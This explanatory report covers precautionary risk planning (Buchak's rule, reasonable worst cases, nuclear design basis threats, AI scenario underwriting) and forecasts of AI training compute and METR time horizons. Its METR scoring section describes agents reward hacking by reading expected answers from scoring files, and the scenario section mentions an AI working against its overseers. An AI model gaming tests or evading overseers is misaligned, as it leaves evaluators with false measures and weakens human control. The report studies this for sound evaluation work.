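A planner can give the worst case more weight than an expected-loss calculation does and still consider the other outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out a rule for this, and *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) applies it to climate policy. An ordinary expected-loss calculation weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak's rule allows a cautious person to give better outcomes less weight than their probabilities and worse outcomes more. With two outcomes, for instance, a cautious person might weight the better one by the square of its probability and give the remaining weight to the worse one.

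Suppose the chance of an attack in the first table is again 10 per cent. The chance of no attack is 0.9, which squared is 0.81, leaving a weight of 0.19 for the attack. Preparing then scores 0.81 × 100 + 0.19 × 300, or 138, and doing nothing scores 0.19 × 1,000, or 190. The cautious planner therefore prepares, although doing nothing has the lower plain expected loss, 100 against 120. Her break-even probability is about 6.5 per cent, roughly half the 12.5 per cent given by plain expected loss. The one percent doctrine would have made her willing to pay a hundred times as much.

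Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable when people choose for themselves. When a decision affects others whose attitudes are unknown, such as future generations, she argues that policymakers should assume those people want as much caution as a reasonable person could. Policymakers should therefore accept high costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. But they can't ignore those costs, because a good enough outcome can outweigh a bad one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of caution is a better reason for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

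It is hard to decide how cautious a reasonable person can be. Squaring the probability is only an illustration, and a planner who cubed it would act at about 4.4 per cent. Attitudes to risk also matter less when a decision comes up many times. A ministry that handles hundreds of small, unrelated risks each year will have total losses close to the expected figure, so extra caution about each one mostly wastes money. Extra caution is more justified when a single disaster could outweigh everything else.

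### Mere possibilities

All defenders of precaution need some way to exclude far-fetched threats, because otherwise anyone could demand action by making up a terrible enough story. Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else in this field accept that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm.

Hansson warns against arguments from mere possibility for this reason. He suggests checking whether the opposite effect is just as possible. Someone might oppose a visible burglar alarm because thieves could infer from it that the house contains valuables, but they could also infer that they are likely to be caught. If nobody has evidence either way, the two possibilities cancel out and neither is a reason to act. If police records show that thieves avoid houses with alarms, the possibilities are no longer equal and the householder has a reason to install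 an alarm.

A realistic threat is hard to define without returning to probability. The philosopher David Resnik lists several signs of plausibility, including precedents, analogies with known cases and a fit with accepted science. On his account, a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly not happen. A nuclear weapon in the hands of al-Qaeda is plausible in this sense because such weapons exist and the group wanted one. These signs do not show how much to spend on a threat, so Resnik asks for "reasonable" measures, which must be effective, cost-effective and proportionate to the threat. To choose them, the planner must again weigh costs against benefits, though less precisely than in the tables.

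### The reasonable worst case

Government planners usually avoid the argument about principles by deciding how extreme a worst case to plan for. Britain's National Risk Register uses a "reasonable worst case", which excludes highly unlikely extremes. The department responsible for each risk writes the scenario with its experts, and officials assign it to one of five likelihood bands, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent.

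This answers much of Schneier's critique. Officials have to argue that a scenario is plausible, not just imagine it, and they do not treat it as certain. But the register does not compare the costs and benefits of preparing, and its probability bands can be too wide to show whether preparing is worthwhile. For example, it gives a pandemic a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years, a range that includes the 12.5 per cent break-even point in the first table.

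The limit can also be far too low. The register's 2017 edition put deaths from pandemic influenza at up to 750,000, but deaths from a newly emerging infectious disease at up to 100. Covid-19, a newly emerging disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. In its first report, in 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the government's reliance on single scenarios and recommended a wider range for each kind of risk. A planner with several scenarios is less likely to prepare for only one disease, but someone still has to decide which extremes to leave out.

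### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators limit which attacks a plant must prepare for, as well as which accidents. The NRC requires guards at American nuclear plants to be able to defeat the attackers described in a "design basis threat". Its public regulation describes a well-trained group, willing to kill and to die, that may attack from several directions with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret. Mock attackers test the guards at each plant at least once every three years.

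The NRC requires plants to prepare as if an attack were coming, rather than multiplying the harm by the probability of an attack. This resembles the one percent doctrine, but the NRC limits how strong an attacker plants must prepare for. A plant's owner therefore knows when the defences are good enough, while a company told to prepare for "the worst" would have no clear point at which to stop hiring guards.

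The limit depends partly on what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle. NRC rules do not require plants to defend against an attack by a foreign state, which is the government's job. The design basis threat also leaves out a deliberate crash by a large airliner, although the NRC separately requires the designers of new reactors to assess one. The design basis threat therefore defines what plants are responsible for, not the worst that terrorists could do, and a terrorist group might still send more attackers than the rule assumes.

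In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that when setting the limit, the NRC had removed some weapons its staff had proposed, after the nuclear industry objected to them. The NRC had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably face, so outsiders could not tell whether it had judged the threat to be smaller or the defence to be too expensive. Either may be a good reason to lower the limit, but the public should know which reason the NRC had.

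### Dark Speculation

Planners for advanced AI have more trouble setting a limit, because many of the harms they worry about have never happened, and there may be others nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be.

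They start from the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. The wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres north-east over named neighbourhoods. Insurers can look up which buildings and workers they cover there and add up the losses. The scenario limits the possible losses by specifying one bomb, one city and a fixed amount of caesium. Insurers mainly estimate losses, not the chance of such an attack, so the results alone cannot justify any particular precaution.

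Carpenter and colleagues would add the missing probability and repeat the exercise many times. In each round:

1. An agency writes a scenario as a chain of specific events.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates of disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
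5. It publishes the scenario and the figures.
6. It writes another scenario and starts again.

The proposal separates the writers from the underwriters because the writers need imagination and may come to think a dramatic story is likely. The underwriters have no story to defend, so they can give a horrifying scenario a probability close to zero. This addresses Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinkers substitute imagination for risk analysis, since the proposal uses both. A scenario that names each step also shows where someone could interrupt it. In one example, where a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent, the authorities could watch for suspicious requests to the model or check laboratories for missing materials.

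Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare this process with an analyst who counts only past disasters and happens to think of a new one with probability π. If a disaster occurs λ times a year and costs ξ on average, that analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose a disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost 100,000. The expected loss is 100 a year. If an analyst has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of the disaster, their estimate will on average include 30 of that loss and leave out 70.

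The result is weaker than it looks, because the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true loss. If the underwriters wrongly put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 per cent, they will estimate a loss of 1,000 when the true figure is 100. The analyst who sometimes overlooks the disaster will average 300, which is closer. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious underwriters could exaggerate a danger enough to make a regulator ban or delay a technology without good reason. They expect separating the two groups to help, but only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. They present no trial showing that underwriters do this for AI, and no disaster like those in the scenarios has yet happened that could correct the underwriters' estimates.

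Some harms will stay outside the estimate however many scenarios people write. Writers tend to think of disasters that resemble familiar ones, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest using varied teams to reduce this bias. Their model also treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack may lead to others and a power failure can spread to transport and finance. The hardest case is an adversary who reads the published scenarios. A terrorist could copy one of them, and an AI system working against its overseers could deliberately do something they had not thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make them harder for outsiders to check.

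They also reject going straight from an imagined catastrophe to the strictest possible rule. They want a team that writes a scenario in which AI ends the world to consider how people would probably respond and what regulators could do. A regulator who gave that one scenario an infinite loss would ban the technology at any probability above zero, regardless of the underwriters' estimates.

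## Projecting the growth of computing power used to train AI

Forecasters have no record of the AI disasters that planners fear, so they often measure what developers put into their models instead. The input they follow most closely is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but nobody can be sure what the model can do until people test it.

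*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives two more reasons to take compute trends seriously. The trends follow from the economics of hardware, and investors who pay for that hardware lose money if they are wrong. But Sarma and colleagues also want outsiders to test the forecasting models built on compute, because few forecasts in this field have reached their target dates. One compute trend is now old enough to test. In May 2018 the AI developer OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

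### How researchers estimate training compute

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, often called "AI and Compute", uses two methods. The more accurate one counts operations from a description of the model. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one picture. Each step is two operations, and learning from a picture takes about three times as much work as processing it. AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, so its training compute was

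0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other method estimates training compute from the hardware and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. OpenAI assumed that the chips achieved 33 per cent of that speed, which gives a total of 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a quantity that grew 300,000-fold.

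Estimates for recent models are based on weaker evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes that the training used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, a figure based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. These figures imply that the chips ran at 56 per cent of their top speed if they used 16-bit arithmetic, or 28 per cent if they used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. If they used 16-bit arithmetic and ran at 33 per cent of their top speed, the share OpenAI used to assume, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

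If a developer reveals too little even for this, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. Such an estimate also can't give early warning of a capability, because researchers can make it only after the model's capabilities have been tested.

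### The 2018 trend projected to 2025

The largest run in OpenAI's analysis trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developer, DeepMind, published it in October 2017, 93 months before Grok 4. Doubling every 3.4 months over that period gives

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP

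The projection is about 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Errors in the inputs do not change the conclusion. If AlphaGo Zero used only a third as much compute as OpenAI thought, the projection is still 17,000 times too high. If the period is counted from the publication of OpenAI's analysis, which shortens it from 93 months to 86, the projection is 12,000 times too high. With the lower figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, it is about 86,000 times too high.

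The doubling time matters more than any of these. OpenAI first gave it as 3.5 months, the figure quoted by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, and later corrected it to 3.4. It also found that compute doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012, so a forecaster who extrapolated from that longer record would have greatly underestimated the growth that followed.

| Doubling time | Projection for July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
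|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP | 50,000 times too high |
| 3.5 months, as first published | 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP | 30,000 times too high |
| 2 years, the trend before 2012 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 230 times too low |

Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the doubling time was in fact about eight months.

A forecaster in 2012 could have made an error almost as large in the other direction by assuming that training compute would double every two years. According to OpenAI (2018), that rate would have multiplied compute by 7 between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but the actual increase was 300,000-fold. The forecast would have been about 43,000 times too low because researchers began to train models on graphics chips, then on many chips at once, and became willing to pay for them.

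OpenAI wrote that the trend might continue for several more years and that cost would eventually limit it, but did not project the trend to 2025. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that training runs growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

Anyone could have used OpenAI's own figures to estimate the latest date at which the trend could end. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, say $5 million, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Compute was growing about tenfold a year. If chips gave 40 per cent more performance per dollar each year, spending had to grow about sevenfold a year and would reach $1 trillion in a little over six years, so the trend had to break by about 2024. OpenAI took the gap between the cost of the largest runs and world hardware spending as a sign that absolute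 limits were far away.

The growth trend ended much sooner. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $490 million, so a run 50,000 times as large would have cost about $25 trillion at the same price per unit of compute.

### Growth since 2020

Growth then resumed at a slower pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported that training compute for the largest language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Spending on training grew 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Together, these account for roughly the whole increase.

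Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth in training compute. Starting from Grok 4, five more years of growth at these rates would lead to a training run of between 5 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030. Fivefold yearly growth would give 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a run would be technically possible by 2030, considering each constraint separately:

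| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible and that power would probably run short first. Compute has to grow only 3.3-fold a year to reach that level from Grok 4 by mid-2030. Fivefold annual growth would pass it in early 2029, so if the estimate is right, the current trend should slow within a few years.

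Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing up to 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips should cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3. With these reductions, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Today's largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt.

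Forecasters can check the trend against construction plans, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 that capacity was equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. At the same rate it would reach 6 million by January 2028, but the largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. That implies a doubling time of about eleven months.

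Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, when longer runs would stop making economic sense. If training time then stopped growing, growth in compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

Money may set a firmer limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have increased their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which the two start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their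 share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five.

After that, they could keep quadrupling only if investment in AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five large technology companies were on track, by the third quarter of 2026, to be investing more than their operations brought in. Its case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

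Developers can also choose to stop training, or governments can make them stop. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, along with the automation of AI research, which could speed up growth. A pause mostly delays growth. If every developer stopped for three months and then returned to fivefold yearly growth, compute at any later date would be a third lower than without the pause. The effect may be smaller, since chip factories and builders would keep working and developers could use the extra capacity to catch up. If only one company pauses and a competitor holds the record for training compute, the pause doesn't affect the record.

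### The largest runs and the best models

A forecaster who tracks only the largest training runs can misjudge the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, as for the post-training that follows. New post-training methods for reasoning then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI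 calls the tenfold saving rough because it rests on limited data and varies between tests.

Like GPT-5, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest runs were growing fivefold a year, which compounds to a factor of 56 over the same period.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, but the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the details private, lack public estimates. Epoch AI has limited data on such models after early 2025. In 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, though fivefold growth a year from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November. Outsiders cannot tell whether growth has slowed or developers have stopped disclosing it, so the fivefold trend is already partly a projection.

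It is also unclear which compute to count. The usual figure covers only the final training run and leaves out experiments. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and researchers have not agreed whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

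### Why compute is a weak guide to threat

The largest training run in OpenAI's 2018 analysis produced AlphaGo Zero, a program that could only play Go. The same analysis lists about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That is one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. A forecaster watching for large runs would have missed the transformer, which was the more important result.

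Training methods also improve, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls every year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. If a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, in two years it will take about 10²⁴ at the lower rate and 3 × 10²¹ at the higher one. At Grok 4's cost per operation, those runs would cost about $1 million and $3,000. An analyst estimating when a small group could train a dangerous model would get very different dates from these two rates, even with a perfect forecast of the largest training runs.

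The disagreement may partly reflect the choice of capability. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

Better methods help the largest developers too. If they help equally at every scale, a fivefold increase in compute has the same effect as a 15-fold to 300-fold increase would have with unchanged methods. A projection based only on compute can therefore underestimate capability even if it overestimates compute.

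Training compute also excludes the computing used to run a model after training. Many models do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer, and a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half to run models for users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

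### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds.

The main argument for a training-compute threshold is that a developer can calculate how much compute a run will use before it starts, so regulators can prepare before anyone knows what the model will do. Regulators can check the figure against the number of chips and the electricity used. The threshold also spares most small firms and university researchers. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million at Grok 4's cost per operation.

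However, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Even a threshold ten times higher would soon cover many models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. If current trends continue, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators would then spend much of their time on models well behind the most advanced ones.

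Meanwhile, improved methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute than the threshold. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer can match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model next year with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single threshold can't serve all regulators for long, because those who want to examine only the leading models have to keep raising it, while those who want to catch every model with a given dangerous capability have to keep lowering it.

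Measurement error can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Epoch AI listed the model at 10²⁵ FLOP because it outperformed an earlier model trained with that much compute. Such errors are a smaller problem for a regulator who can demand the developer's records than for outside researchers.

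A compute threshold is a reasonable trigger for scrutiny, because an evaluation costs little compared with a large training run and a false alarm does limited harm. It is a poor basis for banning a model, since a large run may produce nothing dangerous, or for assuming that a smaller model is safe. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

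## Projecting measured AI capabilities

Regulators can judge a model by its capabilities only if someone can measure them. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters like it because anyone can picture an hour of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* introduces a critique of the measure by reporting that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

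### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours make it a two-hour task. The version that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, and the longest take people about 30 hours.

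AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original study, and METR now uses six. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length, measured by how long it takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.5, and the 80 per cent time horizon is the shorter length at which *p* is 0.8.

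METR first put GPT-5's 50 per cent time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 25 minutes for its 80 per cent time horizon. A logistic curve through those two points has a β of about 0.56 and implies that GPT-5 completes 89 per cent of ten-minute tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 99 per cent reliability gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish a 99 per cent figure, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

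A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50 per cent chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer, and an experienced employee might be much faster.

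### One year on from Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and put the model's 50 per cent time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's January release gives a doubling time of 196 days when the trend is fitted to models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table projects one more year of growth at each rate, in hours.

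| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 31 | 58 | 199 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 59 | 110 | 380 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 150 | 280 | 960 |

The results range from 31 hours, less than a working week, to 960 hours, or 24 working weeks. Raising the starting value from 8.5 to 55 hours multiplies the result by 6.5, and using the shortest fitting window instead of the longest multiplies it by 4.8.

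The statistical error within one window is smaller than the spread between windows. METR's 95 per cent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so a 16-hour time horizon would grow to between 77 and 170 hours in a year. An analyst who published only that range would leave out the projections of 58 and 280 hours from the other windows.

Relying on a short window to project any trend requires a reason. Here, the reason is that developers began to train models for reasoning in a new way around 2024, which makes 280 hours a serious possibility. The 960-hour figure also requires the true starting value to be at the top of its interval, so it is less likely than either assumption alone. It still isn't an upper limit, because growth could speed up further.

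### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The post's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 110 days.

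The new results allow an early check on the table. If Mythos and Astra are about half a year apart, projecting from 16 hours at the three doubling times gives 30, 42 and 66 hours. A 40-hour working week is close to the middle figure. The check is rough, because the new results come from a different set of tasks and the 16 hours was a lower bound. If a doubling time of 3.6 months held for another year, 40 hours would become about 400.

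The update also covers work that a program cannot easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An analyst who projects 400 hours from coding tasks therefore has little basis for applying that figure to a job that consists mostly of such judgements.

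### Human time and difficulty

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks. They assumed only that difficulty rises with human time, and estimated the shape of the curve from the results. The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere.

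In the flat stretch, a 25-minute task is hardly harder for an AI than a three-minute one. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. To check that their curves were better and not just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their curves beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain in accuracy came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era.

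This undermines the minutes that METR assigned to those older models, some of which now fall outside its stated intervals, but not the growth trend. Nguyen and Fithian write that they do not challenge the exponential trend, and when they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the result almost matched METR's chart. The curves nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction hardly affects the starting point for a projection today.

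The end of the projection is open to doubt because METR's tasks stopped at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate beyond that. If two-month tasks are little harder than one-week tasks, a model that can manage a week's work may soon manage two months' work. If they are much harder, time horizons could stall for a while even though models keep improving. The 280-hour figure assumes that the straight line continues through a range in which METR had no tasks when it fitted the trend.

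The human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with this uncertainty included. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them raises time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

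The doubling time is robust because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. Such an error mostly shifts forecast dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it moves the arrival of any given time horizon by about five months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

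*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) also found fast growth in mathematics. It applied METR's method to 50 problems from a website that records how quickly its users solve each new puzzle. The best models in April 2026 had time horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours, doubling about every 75 days. Holmes and Schmitt took human times from the five fastest solvers, who are much quicker than an ordinary professional, so these hours are not comparable with METR's. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

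### The ceiling of the task suite

METR can find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time only if the model fails enough tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable.

A time horizon estimated from only 31 long tasks is imprecise. As a rough calculation, if a model completes about half of them, and the tasks are independent, the 95 per cent range for its true success rate is roughly 32 to 68 per cent. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, the estimated time horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.5. METR's intervals are similar. When it increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times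 the central estimate to 2.3 times.

A ceiling can make growth look slower than it is, because models that solve nearly every task get similar scores even if one is far more capable. It can also make growth look faster, because a few lucky successes on the longest tasks can greatly lengthen the estimated time horizon. Changing the tasks helps with the ceiling but also changes the measured trend. When METR adopted a new task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models largely overlapped. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

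### How METR scores cheating

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer in the scoring program's files. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the score.

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model passes 20 of the 31 long tasks but cheats on six of those 20. Its success rate is 65 per cent if METR counts the cheating as success, 45 per cent if it counts it as failure, and 56 per cent if it leaves those six tasks out. If the whole success-rate curve of a model like GPT-5 shifts accordingly, counting cheating as success gives a time horizon 2.6 times as long as counting it as failure.

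None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated did not do the work, but it might have been able to, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. An analyst looking for the worst case should ask for the result under each rule, because a factor of 2.6 equals about four months of growth at the fastest of METR's January doubling times and about nine months at the slowest.

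### Forecasts that were too low

METR published its original trend in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to four hours by May 2026, fourteen months later, but Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Even the top of the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 106 minutes, would have grown to about seven hours, which is below the bottom of the interval for Mythos. METR had noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. That rate gives about 11 hours, which is inside the interval for Mythos, so the trend from the shorter window was more accurate in this case.

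The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the same data has also failed so far. Its halfway point was June 2025, when the best time horizons on METR's January scale were about two hours. That implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded this ceiling with a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and Mythos exceeded it by far more.

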